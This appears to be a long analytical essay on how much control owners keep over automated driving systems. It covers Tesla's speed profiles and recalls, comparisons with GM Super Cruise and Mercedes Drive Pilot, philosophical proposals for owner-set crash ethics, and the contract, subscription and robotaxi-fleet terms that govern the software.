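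Some drivers are more likely than others to misuse a cancel button. Ordinary drivers seldom switch emergency braking off, so making it non-cancellable would gain little. The case for doing so is stronger with drunk drivers, because alcohol both makes the intervention necessary and impairs the decision to cancel it. Similar reasoning applies to drivers whom a court has found to speed habitually.

The false-alarm objection concerns the premise about relative harm, and on that premise the technology does better than the table suggests. NHTSA values the deaths in alcohol-related crashes at about $165 billion for 2023. A system with 99.9% accuracy that prevented all of them would break even if each sober trip it blocked cost about $730, or about $365 if it prevented half the deaths. Most blocked trips would cost less, perhaps a taxi fare and a missed meeting. But the estimate assumes that the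 equipment is free and that drivers can't bypass it, and it treats every blocked trip as an average one.

An emergency can differ from the average case. Suppose the woman in Austin has had wine with dinner when her brother develops chest pains, and the ambulance is half an hour away. Driving him may be the right choice, and a car that refuses to start would prevent it. A car that limits her to 30 miles per hour with the hazard lights on would still let her drive him, though more slowly. The same reasoning counts against stopping a car already in motion, since NHTSA warns that a stop in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences.

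The objection that drivers have not consented has limited force, because the people a drunk driver hits did not consent to the risk either, and the state already requires drivers to have a licence and wear a seat belt. The objection is stronger for a sober driver who has done nothing wrong. A court-ordered limiter follows a hearing, and the person can usually appeal, whereas Section 24220 would apply a similar restriction to everyone based on a sensor reading. That is hard to justify with today's accuracy. The case for it would be fairly strong if the detector were much better, drivers could quickly repeat the test, and the system limited the car's speed instead of preventing it from moving.

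## What an owner can set, from speed to ethical priorities

A driver who cannot cancel what a car does at a given moment may still have influenced it earlier through the settings, though how much varies widely between systems. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) and General Motors' Super Cruise, which steers hands-free on roads the company has mapped, are both driver assistance systems. Drive Pilot, the eyes-off system that Mercedes has left out of its latest models, gives the owner far fewer choices than either.

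### Settings in three owner's manuals

The comparison below draws on the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, GMC's *How to Use Super Cruise*, and Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024).

| Decision | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | GM Super Cruise | Mercedes Drive Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Driver chooses; otherwise the car takes the most probable path or suggests a destination | Driver chooses; the car can follow the route on mapped roads | Driver chooses, but the system only keeps to its lane |
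| Speed | One of five profiles | An exact speed, with optional matching to speed limit signs on some cars | System decides, up to 40 mph |
| Gap to the car ahead | No separate setting | Driver chooses | System decides |
| Lane changes | Profile affects how often; the indicator requests or cancels one | Driver can switch automatic changes on or off, or request one | None; changing lanes by hand ends automated driving |
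| Arrival | Park, or stop at the kerb | Driver parks | Driver parks |

While Drive Pilot is on, the system does the driving and the person isn't responsible for obeying traffic law, so Mercedes sets the speed and the gap. That responsibility and the choice of speed return to the person as soon as they steer, brake or accelerate. Drivers using Super Cruise or Tesla's system are responsible the whole time, but Super Cruise lets them pick an exact speed while Tesla lets them pick only a driving style.

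Tesla does not let the driver turn off the camera monitoring that checks their attention. It suspends FSD for a week after five "strikeouts", trips on which the system shut off because the driver kept ignoring warnings. A Mercedes driver can switch the driver camera off, but Drive Pilot will not start without it. Tesla has long let owners refuse to send it cabin-camera clips, according to its manuals. Mercedes keeps a record in the car of when control passed between driver and system. A workshop can read it out for the owner, and the authorities may be able to demand it too.

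Even strategic choices, such as the route and the parking space, are becoming partly automatic. Tesla began releasing version 15 of its software to some American owners on November 21, 2026. According to Tesla Mag's *FSD V15*, it picks routes with a model trained on other Tesla drivers' preferences and picks parking spaces based on the owner's history. Drivers can override both choices. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) describes a planned feature that would let drivers point to an exact spot on the screen and have the car try to reach it.

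### The rolling-stop recall

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of customers a function called "rolling stop". It let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, without stopping. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company listed seven conditions that all had to hold:

- the owner had enabled the function in the profile settings
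- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h)
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- it could see well enough on the approach
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. The law requires a full stop, though many human drivers roll through stop signs with less care than this. An owner could easily allow rolling stops without much thought. InsideEVs reported that version 10.3 of the software offered three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, and that the last two allowed rolling stops. An owner who chose Average was therefore also letting the car break the law.

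Tesla met NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided the next day to recall 53,822 cars. It removed the function with an over-the-air update. The company knew of no crash or injury that the function had caused. Elon Musk wrote that there had been "no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

The software had not malfunctioned. In its required filing, Tesla explained the cause of the defect by describing how it had designed the function to work. The owner's consent did not remove the need for a recall. American law requires manufacturers to recall cars with a safety defect, and entering a junction without stopping may raise the risk of a collision for people who had no say in the setting.

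A year later NHTSA raised a similar concern about speed. At the time, drivers could set an offset, meaning how far above or below the detected limit the car should travel. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), covering 362,758 cars, lists four situations in which the software might break traffic law before some drivers intervened. One was adjusting speed in certain variable speed zones, based on detected signs, the driver's offset or both. NHTSA (2023) stated more directly that software allowing a vehicle to exceed speed limits increases the risk of a crash. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but it recalled the cars.

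The remedy was to improve the software's behaviour, and Tesla did not remove the offset. The manual for some older cars still describes a percentage that drivers can add to the detected speed limit. This recall is therefore weaker evidence than the first that a manufacturer may not offer an unlawful setting.

### Speed profiles and "Mad Max"

In October 2025 Tesla added two profiles, one slower and one faster than those it already had. The release notes, which Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* reproduces, also changed the scroll wheel on the steering wheel, so that it selected a profile instead of an exact offset. The manual defines the five profiles like this:

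| Profile | Tesla's description |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit; "at or below" it in Tesla's later wording |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes, with minimal lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more lane changes still |

Only the definition of the Sloth profile mentions the speed limit. The others describe the car's speed relative to traffic or to another profile, so a driver cannot tell from the manual how fast the car will go. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* describes a video of a Tesla in Mad Max mode travelling at 84 mph where the limit was 65. At that speed a car has 67% more kinetic energy than at the limit.

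NHTSA responded within weeks. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reported that the agency was asking Tesla for information, and quoted NHTSA's statement that the "human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic law. Tesla had just reposted a description of the mode as weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace".

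That is a softer line than the agency took on rolling stops. It had opened its investigation into traffic violations by FSD earlier in the same month, and by December it had 80 reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the letter that defines the alleged defect, lists red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and violations at railway crossings, but not speeding. The agency could still include speeding, because the list is open-ended and speed limits are posted on signs, but there is little indication so far that it intends to.

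Many owners want to be able to set their own maximum speed again. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in August 2026 that the company had no plans to restore the setting, which he called an "anti pattern", according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Some owners find the Standard profile too fast, others have seen Mad Max travel below the limit, and a profile's behaviour can change from one update to the next. Whichever profile is in use, the driver pays any speeding ticket. Elluswamy may think the software should learn what people like without making them adjust a number. That is a reasonable aim for comfort, but a driver who is responsible for the car's speed has good reason to want to set it.

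In the version 15 release, an owner who chooses a faster profile also gets less strict attention monitoring. During a two-second glance away, a car covers 58 metres at 65 mph and 75 metres at 84 mph, so if strictness varies with speed at all, stricter monitoring at higher speeds would be safer.

Version 15 can also slow the car when it detects a speed camera. According to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile, and after two cancellations at the same camera the car no longer slows there. The function has an effect only when the car would otherwise pass the camera too fast. In the same release, Tesla also announced better handling of speed in school zones and bad weather.

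### When the manufacturer answers for a setting

The two recalls suggest a rule, although no statute states it. An owner may choose among lawful behaviours, but if a manufacturer offers settings that allow unlawful ones, a safety regulator can make it withdraw or repair them. The driver can still get a ticket for the unlawful manoeuvre, because the driver's duty to obey traffic law is separate from the manufacturer's duty to sell safe cars.

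Some settings are lawful only for some drivers. Tesla owners can let the car use carpool lanes, which are usually open only to cars carrying a passenger. The manufacturer should be able to offer that option because the driver knows who is in the car and the option has an obvious lawful use, unlike the rolling stop, which had none.

Ordinary cruise control is a more serious counterexample. For decades, carmakers have let drivers set it to 80 mph where the limit is 65, and regulators have not treated that as a defect. If the rule covered every device that lets a driver break the law, it would also cover the accelerator.

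The difference is probably who picks the unlawful behaviour. With cruise control, the driver sets a speed and can compare it with the sign. With a profile such as Hurry, the driver sets a preference and the software converts it into a speed the driver has not seen in advance. On this reading, Tesla's responsibility grew when it replaced the offset with profiles, because it took over a decision its customers used to make. NHTSA's statement about Mad Max does not reflect that, and the agency's practice seems to support the rule firmly for rolling stops but only weakly for speed.

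The choices also depend on the country. In June 2026 The Driven tested the Australian version of the software and listed Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry, but not Mad Max.

When a car has no driver, its operator has no one to share responsibility with. In October 2026 NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency estimates that the fleet concerned has about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The evidence so far is thin, consisting of three videos and four listed incidents, with no crashes, and the agency has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to investigate (UA.News, *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*). If the allegation is right, Tesla cannot blame a passenger, because no passenger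 chose the speed.

### Driving with the flow of traffic

The hardest case for the rule is speeding along with other traffic. The woman in Austin is on a freeway with a 65 mph limit, in dry weather, and the cars around her are doing 75. She has selected Standard, which Tesla describes as matching the flow of traffic, so her car does 75 too.

The usual defence of keeping up with faster traffic is that a slow car among fast ones is a hazard. David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways found that crash rates were lowest near the average speed and rose for cars going faster or slower. Later researchers pointed out that many slow cars in such data were turning or stopping. *Driving speed and the risk of road crashes* (2006), a review by Letty Aarts and Ingrid van Schagen, found higher crash rates for cars that were faster than the traffic around them, but no convincing evidence of the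 same for slower ones. Keeping up is more comfortable and avoids being overtaken constantly, but it saves only 1.2 minutes over ten miles, and the safety case for it is weaker than most drivers believe.

In Texas, exceeding the posted limit is prima facie evidence of an unreasonable speed, so she can try to persuade a court that 75 mph was reasonable in the circumstances. On a California freeway, the 65 mph maximum is absolute. The same profile could therefore be arguably lawful in Texas and plainly unlawful in California, and under the rule the manufacturer would be responsible for it only in California.

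A manufacturer could avoid the problem by capping the car at the speed limit and letting the driver exceed it with the accelerator. Mercedes caps Drive Pilot in this way, although at 40 mph in heavy traffic the car would rarely exceed the limit anyway. The cap would annoy customers, and some would switch the system off, but it would leave the decision to speed with the driver, who gets the ticket.

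A regulator could instead write a tolerance into the rules, for example 5 mph above the limit when surrounding traffic is already moving that fast. Police officers already apply informal tolerances, but they can easily adjust for the weather or a nearby school. A tolerance in software applies across more than a million cars and soon becomes the real limit. If governments want traffic to move at 75, raising the limit seems more honest. Until they do, many drivers will dislike the rule. If a profile by itself takes the car over an absolute limit, the manufacturer is responsible as well as the driver, even when the speed is normal.

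### The proposal to let owners set the car's ethics

A faster driving profile benefits the people in the car and puts part of the added risk on people outside it. Some philosophers and lawyers have asked whether owners should make that kind of choice openly, by setting whom the car should protect when a crash is unavoidable.

Jason Millar, a Canadian philosopher and engineer, posed the best-known example in 2014 in an article for the website Robohub. A driverless car approaches a narrow mountain tunnel, and a child trips and falls in the entrance. The car can go straight on and kill the child, or swerve into the rock and kill its only passenger. In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2014), Millar argued that a designer who settles such a case in advance acts as a proxy for the user. His comparison is with medicine, where a doctor may not decide a patient's end-of-life treatment without asking.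 The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some choices about a person's own life and death are deeply personal, and reasonable people make them differently.
2. Someone who makes such a choice for a competent adult without permission is being paternalistic.
3. A car programmed to swerve, or not to swerve, makes such a choice on its designer's behalf.
4. The designer should therefore leave the choice to the user, or at least obtain informed consent.

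The comparison with medicine works for only one of the options. A passenger who would rather die than kill a child is deciding about their own life, like a patient who refuses treatment, but a passenger who tells the car to go straight on is deciding about the child's life, and no doctor would let a patient do that. Millar's argument therefore supports a right to choose self-sacrifice much better than a right to refuse it.

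*The Ethical Knob* (2017), by the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, describes a dial that would let passengers set a car's ethical priorities. The dial would range from an altruistic setting, which favours people outside the car, to an egoistic one, which favours those inside, with an impartial setting in the middle.

In an invented example, swerving would kill the car's one passenger with a probability of 90%. Going straight on would kill each of two pedestrians with a probability of 50%, so the expected number of pedestrian deaths is one. The dial gives a weight of *w* to the passenger and 1 − *w* to each pedestrian. The car swerves if 0.9*w* is less than 1 − *w*, that is, if *w* is below about 0.53. At the impartial setting of 0.5 it swerves and probably kills the passenger. Few owners would realise that a slight turn towards egoism would reverse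 the decision.

Contissa and colleagues' main reason for the dial is legal. Many legal systems do not punish a person who harms someone else to escape immediate death, under a doctrine usually called necessity. A programmer who writes the same choice into software months earlier is in no danger and may not have that defence. If the passenger sets the dial, they argue, the legal position is closer to that of a human driver. This argument is weakened by the fact that the passenger also sets the dial in advance, perhaps while parked at home. Unlike the programmer, though, the passenger will be in danger when the choice takes effect.

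### Why individual settings could leave everyone worse off

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller replied in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that personal ethics settings would produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each sometimes ride in their own car and sometimes walk in the path of the other's. A car that minimises total harm exposes its owner to 1 unit of risk and people outside to 1 unit. A car that protects its owner above all reduces the owner's risk to 0 and raises the risk to people outside to 3. Each person's total risk is the risk from riding in their own car plus the risk from walking near the other's.

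| | Ben's car minimises total harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's car minimises total harm** | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana 4, Ben 1 |
| **Ana's car protects Ana** | Ana 1, Ben 4 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

If Ben's car minimises harm, Ana lowers her risk from 2 to 1 by choosing self-protection. If Ben's car protects Ben, she lowers it from 4 to 3. The selfish setting is better for her either way, and the same is true for Ben, so they both choose it and each ends up with a risk of 3 instead of 2. A well-meaning owner may also switch to the selfish setting after noticing that others are taking advantage. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should prescribe one setting that minimises harm for everybody, and that self-interested people would agree to this.

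The dilemma arises only when a selfish setting harms others more than it protects the owner, here 2 units against 1. If a selfish car protected its passenger by 2 units and harmed others by only 1, everyone would be safer with selfish cars. The dilemma also depends on people walking and riding in similar proportions. Someone who never owns a car gets no benefit from a selfish setting and bears all of its harm, which strengthens the argument for a common rule, but a frequent rider who rarely walks has less reason to agree to one.

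Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found attitudes like Ana's in six online surveys of Americans, reported in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 50, compared with 19 for a car that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save a larger number of pedestrians.

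Gogoll and Müller's solution does badly in the same surveys. The median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 if the government did not prescribe harm-minimising software and 21 if it did. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a rule could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose driverless cars prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the prescribed setting prevents 10 more. A rule that reduced the use of these cars by just over 1% would then do more harm than good. The surveys probably exaggerate the effect, because respondents imagined their own deaths just before saying what they would buy, while buyers in a showroom are more likely to think about the price.

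### Targeting, and Germany's rules of 2017

Patrick Lin, an American philosopher, made a different argument against the dial in *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014). He argued that a car that chooses whom to hit resembles a weapon choosing a target, and that an owner who sets the criteria has planned the injury in advance. His best example is a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists. Software that minimises harm would steer the car into the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and this would penalise riders for taking care. Owners could make things worse by choosing criteria based on prejudice.

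Lin also doubted that letting customers choose would protect the manufacturer, since it would still have decided to offer the choice. The rolling-stop recall supports his view, because Tesla had to remove the function even though customers had switched it on themselves.

A German government ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules in June 2017. Several of them are relevant to ethical settings that an owner could adjust. In an unavoidable accident, the rules prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another. The commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but its members did not fully agree on how far that went. Under the rules, people who take part in creating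 the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

That last rule excludes the egoistic end of the dial, at least when the victim is a bystander. It does not clearly exclude the altruistic end, so an owner could perhaps still ask the car to protect others first. The commission's rules are not binding by themselves, but Germany has since put part of them into its road traffic act. Under the act, a driverless vehicle that cannot avoid endangering human lives may not weigh them by personal characteristics, so a manufacturer could not lawfully offer German owners a setting that does this.

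### Whether cars ever face such choices

Many researchers think this debate misdescribes driving. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids point out that the philosopher's dilemma stipulates who will die, while a car has only uncertain estimates. A car in Millar's tunnel would have to identify the object as a child, predict that braking would fail and estimate with confidence that hitting the wall would kill its passenger. Such cases must be extremely rare, and a car that detected the child early enough to weigh the options could usually slow down instead. Heather Roff's *The Folly of Trolleys* (2018) adds that the software continually selects among possible movements, based on what it has learned or what its engineers have specified, rather than stopping to choose between victims.

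Today's products don't let the owner make such a choice either. Drive Pilot can only brake or swerve within its lane, so it would not steer into the tunnel wall.

A rare choice can still matter, since software used for billions of miles will meet unusual cases. The stronger criticism of trolley problems is that the same moral question comes up constantly in less dramatic forms. Noah Goodall argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that ordinary driving already distributes risk. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room moves closer to the oncoming lorry. Johannes Himmelreich's *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) gives examples such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a limited view.

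Speed is the clearest case, and owners can already set it. If a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops just short of the pedestrian. At 35 mph the same car hits the pedestrian at about 20 mph. An owner who picks a faster profile to save a few minutes makes this outcome slightly more likely on every street, even if the car has no explicit ethical setting and never faces a dilemma like the tunnel problem.

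Gogoll and Müller's argument therefore applies better to speed than to the cases they had in mind. Each driver gains a little time by going faster, but most of the added risk of death falls on pedestrians, who gain nothing. Governments addressed this long ago by imposing one setting on everyone, the speed limit, and people kept buying cars.

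## What service contracts tell the owner

An owner can choose a speed profile only while the manufacturer offers it. The software contract determines how freely the manufacturer may change the software and what the owner can do in response.

A Tesla buyer agrees to several documents. Tesla's *Motor Vehicle Order Agreement*, the American contract for the car, consists of the car's configuration, a price sheet and standard terms that take effect on the day of the order. Separate agreements, which differ by country, cover the driving software, and some refer to support pages on Tesla's website. The subscription agreement for Australia and New Zealand makes the customer agree to "everything said here and on that support page". Tesla can edit the page, so it can presumably change some of the terms without sending customers a new agreement. The terms of Tesla's *Luxe Package* (2025), a bundle that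 came with new Model S, Model X and Cybertruck vehicles, are better on this point, because the agreement overrides a support page wherever the two differ.

### Who answers for the driving

Tesla's terms leave responsibility with the driver. Under the Luxe terms, the software does not "replace you as the driver". The Australian agreement makes the customer responsible for speeding, parking and other violations "even when it is in use". Police would usually hold the customer responsible even without a contract, because someone using a Level 2 system is legally the driver. The clause matters more between the customer and Tesla, because the customer has agreed in advance to pay speeding fines even though the software picks the exact speed.

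Both documents are also written to bind anyone else who drives the car, so someone who borrows it supposedly accepts terms they have probably never seen.

General Motors takes the same position on Super Cruise, which also needs a supervising driver. Mercedes-Benz, by contrast, said publicly that it would accept legal responsibility while its Drive Pilot system was driving. That commitment applies only within the system's narrow operating domain and only if the person in the driver's seat does what a fallback user must, so someone who slept through a takeover request probably could not rely on it.

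Nor does the commitment settle who pays an injured person first. In Germany an injured pedestrian could still claim from the car's keeper.

Mercedes could afford the commitment partly because it had kept control of speed and following distance. The commitment also covered slow traffic in good weather, which is about the cheapest kind of driving to take responsibility for. Covering the trips people take with Tesla's software, including those on city streets at night, would cost far more. Buyers of the updated S-Class and EQS, which lack Drive Pilot, are responsible for the driving themselves.

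| | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | GM Super Cruise | Mercedes Drive Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the driving | Driver | Driver | Mercedes, if the user meets the conditions |
| How an American customer pays | $99 a month; outright purchase ended in February 2026 | A plan that comes with the new car for a limited period, then a subscription | $2,500 a year |
| If the person keeps ignoring the system | It switches off; five such trips bring a one-week suspension | It stops the car and stays off until the driver restarts the car | It stops the car |
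| What the next owner gets | The software, if the seller had bought it outright | The equipment, which needs an active plan | The equipment, which needs a subscription |

### What an outright purchase buys

Until February 2026, Americans could buy Tesla's Full Self-Driving for $8,000 or subscribe for $99 a month, according to eCommerceNews' *Tesla shifts Full Self-Driving to subscription-only model* (2026). At those prices, a subscriber would have paid more than a buyer after 81 months, or nearly seven years. Tesla has since ended outright sales in most markets, and more than half of its paying customers now subscribe, as Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) reported in October. China is an exception, where Tesla has just begun selling its assistance software for a single payment of ¥64,000, about $9,600, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands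 Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026).

The Luxe terms do not specify whether the customer owns a copy of the software or holds a licence to use it. In practice, the package works like a licence that the owner cannot move to another car. When the car is sold, the package passes automatically to the buyer, but the free charging and the premium data connection end.

Buying the software outright therefore makes financial sense mainly for owners who keep the car. Someone who paid $8,000 and sold the car after four years could have subscribed for the same period for $4,752. The purchase costs less only if the software adds more than about $3,250 to the resale price.

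A subscriber instead risks a price increase. In its American and Australian subscription agreements, Tesla promises a month's notice of any increase. A disappointed subscriber can leave at the end of the month, while a purchaser has paid for all the later years in advance. For much of the product's history, that meant paying for abilities it did not have yet.

### How the software may change or stop

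Under the Luxe terms, features may change or end "at any time and without notice". The Australian agreement also says features may change, and it makes their activation depend on regulatory approval and on reliability "far in excess of human drivers". This condition is odd because the software already runs on customers' cars. The wording is probably left over from years ago, when Tesla used similar language to sell unfinished features. The agreement cites billions of miles of experience as the proof of reliability, but it does not give a failure rate or name anyone to judge whether the software has met the standard.

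Tesla's broadest clause about updates is in its terms for Premium Connectivity, the paid data connection for services such as music and live traffic. It lets Tesla change the software behind that service remotely "without notifying you or seeking your consent". The agreement for the driving software, on the same web page, has no such sentence, so owners who quote the clause as proof that they have consented to any change in how the car drives are reading it too broadly. This makes little practical difference, though, because a general right to change features would already cover an update that makes the Standard profile faster.

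Owners normally start updates themselves, so they can delay them. Tesla's American new-car warranty discourages delay by excluding damage that results from failing to install an update after a notification. An owner who prefers the earlier driving style can keep it for a while, but none of these agreements gives a right to it. Some changes should reach every car anyway. For example, once Tesla had recalled the rolling-stop function, customers who liked it had a weak claim to keep it.

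Access can also stop because of the driver's behaviour. Tesla may suspend or cancel an Australian subscription for anything "unauthorised or inappropriate", words that the agreement does not define. The agreement gives an email address for disputes but no procedure for appealing against a suspension. The Irish terms from Tesla (2026) are more precise and allow technical mechanisms that temporarily suspend the function when they detect misuse or inattentive use. They also let Tesla cancel when the customer is not at fault, on 14 days' notice to the end of a billing period, with a refund of the unused part of any prepaid fee.

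Some power to suspend is reasonable, since a supervised system depends on its supervisor for safety. It is less clear that a week is the right length, because the same inattentive person has to do all the steering during that time. GM's shorter lockout avoids that problem but may teach the driver less. It is hard to say which does more good without data on how people drive after a suspension.

The Australian agreement also limits what a customer can win. If there is a disagreement, Tesla will reimburse at most one monthly payment. At the American price that would be $99, which is less than many speeding fines. (Whether consumer law allows such a cap is a separate matter.)

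### Commercial use and arbitration

The Luxe Package is not available for cars used as taxis, for ride-hailing or for deliveries. Its maintenance, tyre and windscreen plans separately exclude damage or costs from carrying passengers for hire. An owner who drives for a ride-hailing company at weekends is therefore outside the terms, even if the software works the same way as on private trips.

Tesla's American order agreement has also for years sent disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court, while the Australian agreement accepts the jurisdiction of the New South Wales courts. American buyers who object have had to opt out in writing within 30 days, and few seem to do so. When owners sued over Tesla's claims about its driver assistance, Tesla (2022) told the court that all the named plaintiffs except one had an arbitration agreement. In another case, Tesla argued that the buyer of a Model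 Y had twice agreed to arbitrate, first when ordering the car and again in the sale agreement at delivery. GM's terms for OnStar, the connected service on which Super Cruise relies, also provide for arbitration.

An arbitration clause can apply to a customer's next car. In 2024 Tesla let some owners move their Full Self-Driving software to a new vehicle. The *Full Self-Driving Capability Transfer Agreement* sent disputes to arbitration under the new car's order agreement, so an owner who had opted out in 2019 would probably have had to opt out again. Tesla could also treat owners who never signed the transfer form as having accepted it the first time they drove with the software on.

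Arbitration affects control of the software as well as refunds, because an arbitrator usually decides for one customer. If an owner proves that an update removed a feature they had paid for, Tesla may have to compensate that owner, but it has no duty to restore the feature on everyone else's car.

### A buyer from August 2019

Oliver Abcarius bought Tesla's package, then called "Full Self-Driving Capability", for a 2018 Model 3 on August 12, 2019. Tesla had been selling it since 2016, at prices that later reached $15,000, on the understanding that over-the-air updates would eventually make the car fully autonomous. In October 2016 the company had written in a blog post that every car it was producing had the hardware for full autonomy. Tesla's order page in 2019 told buyers that the features then available needed active supervision, but it presented supervision as a temporary requirement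 that would end as the software improved.

In March 2024 Tesla renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The purchase page stopped offering new customers full autonomy, though a support page still described it, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Updates FSD Package, Can Now Only Buy FSD Supervised*. The new name did not by itself change what Abcarius had bought five years earlier. Tesla deleted the 2016 blog post in August 2024.

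Three events in early 2026 made Abcarius's position worse. Tesla ended outright sales after February 14 and free transfers to a new car on March 31. Then in April, Musk told investors that cars with Hardware 3, the older of the two Tesla computers, could not run unsupervised driving. Gizmodo's *Tesla Owners Say Their Old FSD Contracts Were Quietly Changed* quotes him as saying that Hardware 3 has an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor. An owner who had turned down a free transfer in March because they expected the old car to get the promised update learned only after the offer had ended that it would not. Tesla offered these owners a discounted trade-in.

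In June 2026 Abcarius looked up his purchase agreement in his Tesla account because he wanted to ask for a refund. The entry now read "Full-Self Driving (Supervised) – August 12, 2019", although Tesla did not add "Supervised" to the product's name until 2024. The link led to an invalid page. The agreement for the Model Y his wife bought with the package in May 2020 would not open either. Their other Tesla documents opened normally. Electrek's *Tesla retroactively added ‘supervised’ to FSD contracts owners signed years ago* found other owners with the same problem, all with Hardware 3 cars.

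Electrek describes this as Tesla modifying contracts that customers had already signed, but the evidence for that is mixed. The changed title and the dead link are well documented, though a clumsy renaming of the product across Tesla's database could explain both. Nobody has produced an old agreement whose clauses now read differently. But the fault affected exactly the documents that owners would need in a dispute, and Tesla did not immediately respond when Gizmodo asked about it. Even if the fault was innocent, it leaves customers badly placed, because most rely on the copy that Tesla keeps. Owners who saved their agreement when they bought the car do not have this problem.

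At Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, 2026, a shareholder asked whether Hardware 3 owners would again be able to transfer the software to a new car and get a discount for having waited. Musk answered "Yes" but gave no discount amount, start date or eligibility rules, Teslarati reported.

Such a transfer would spare the owner a subscription on the new car, which at today's price of $99 a month costs $1,188 a year, or $8,316 over seven years. Tesla would gain too, because transfers would keep Hardware 3 buyers in its count of active subscriptions when they change cars. Musk's pay award includes a milestone of 10 million active subscriptions, and the company counts people who paid upfront towards it.

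But Abcarius cannot act on the word "Yes". If Tesla reuses its 2024 terms, he would have to buy another Tesla and give up the software on his old Model 3, which would lower the car's resale value. Tesla could also withdraw the offer at any time without notice.

### Customers' cars in Tesla's robotaxi fleet

Tesla plans to introduce unsupervised driving in customers' cars through its taxi business first. On the company's October 21, 2026 earnings call, Ashok Elluswamy said the first step, due in the second quarter of 2027, would let owners add their cars to a fleet that Tesla manages inside its service zones, Lambert reported. The cars would also have to fit the service's management systems, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026).

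Earnings calls are a poor source of rights. Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), for the first quarter, opens with the usual warning that the company's comments are predictions and that results may differ materially. Elluswamy acknowledged that the main obstacles are still technical and might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027. The date has moved so often that it is not a good reason to buy a car now.

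How much the zones would restrict an owner depends on the city. In October, Lambert described them as mostly small slices of six metropolitan areas. The Miami zone covered mainly West Miami and a strip towards two neighbouring suburbs. But on December 2 Tesla enlarged its Austin zone to 690 square miles, from about 20 in June 2025, and according to Teslarati roughly 70% of the metropolitan area's population lives inside it.

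Suppose the woman in Austin adds a Model Y to the fleet. If the plan holds, the car could probably take her across the city to her brother's house without supervision, though perhaps by slower roads, since Tesla has not yet started its highway service there. She would have to drive or supervise the car to get to Georgetown, because the zone stops just short of it.

| Decision | Her car today, with FSD (Supervised) | Her car in the fleet, as Tesla has outlined it |
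|---|---|---|
| Where it may drive | Almost anywhere, while she supervises | Tesla's zones, when nobody supervises |
| Who manages its trips | She does | Tesla |
| Who gets a traffic ticket in Texas | She does, as the driver | Tesla, if the car runs under Tesla's state authorisation |
| Who pays for insurance, cleaning and damage | She does | Not published |
| When she can have it back | It never leaves her | Not published |

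An owner who lets a service use her Model Y to carry paying passengers would give up mostly strategic decisions, such as where the car goes and whom it carries. The car would keep its steering wheel and pedals, so she could still drive it, but only when it is within reach. If her child's school phones at three in the afternoon while the car is 15 miles away with a passenger, she would need a contractual right to call it back and a time limit for its return.

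In exchange, the owner would have fewer burdens, since Tesla would presumably set the driving profile, handle calls for remote assistance and receive the traffic tickets. This would match responsibility to control more fairly than the current software does, because she would no longer pay fines for a speed that somebody else chose.

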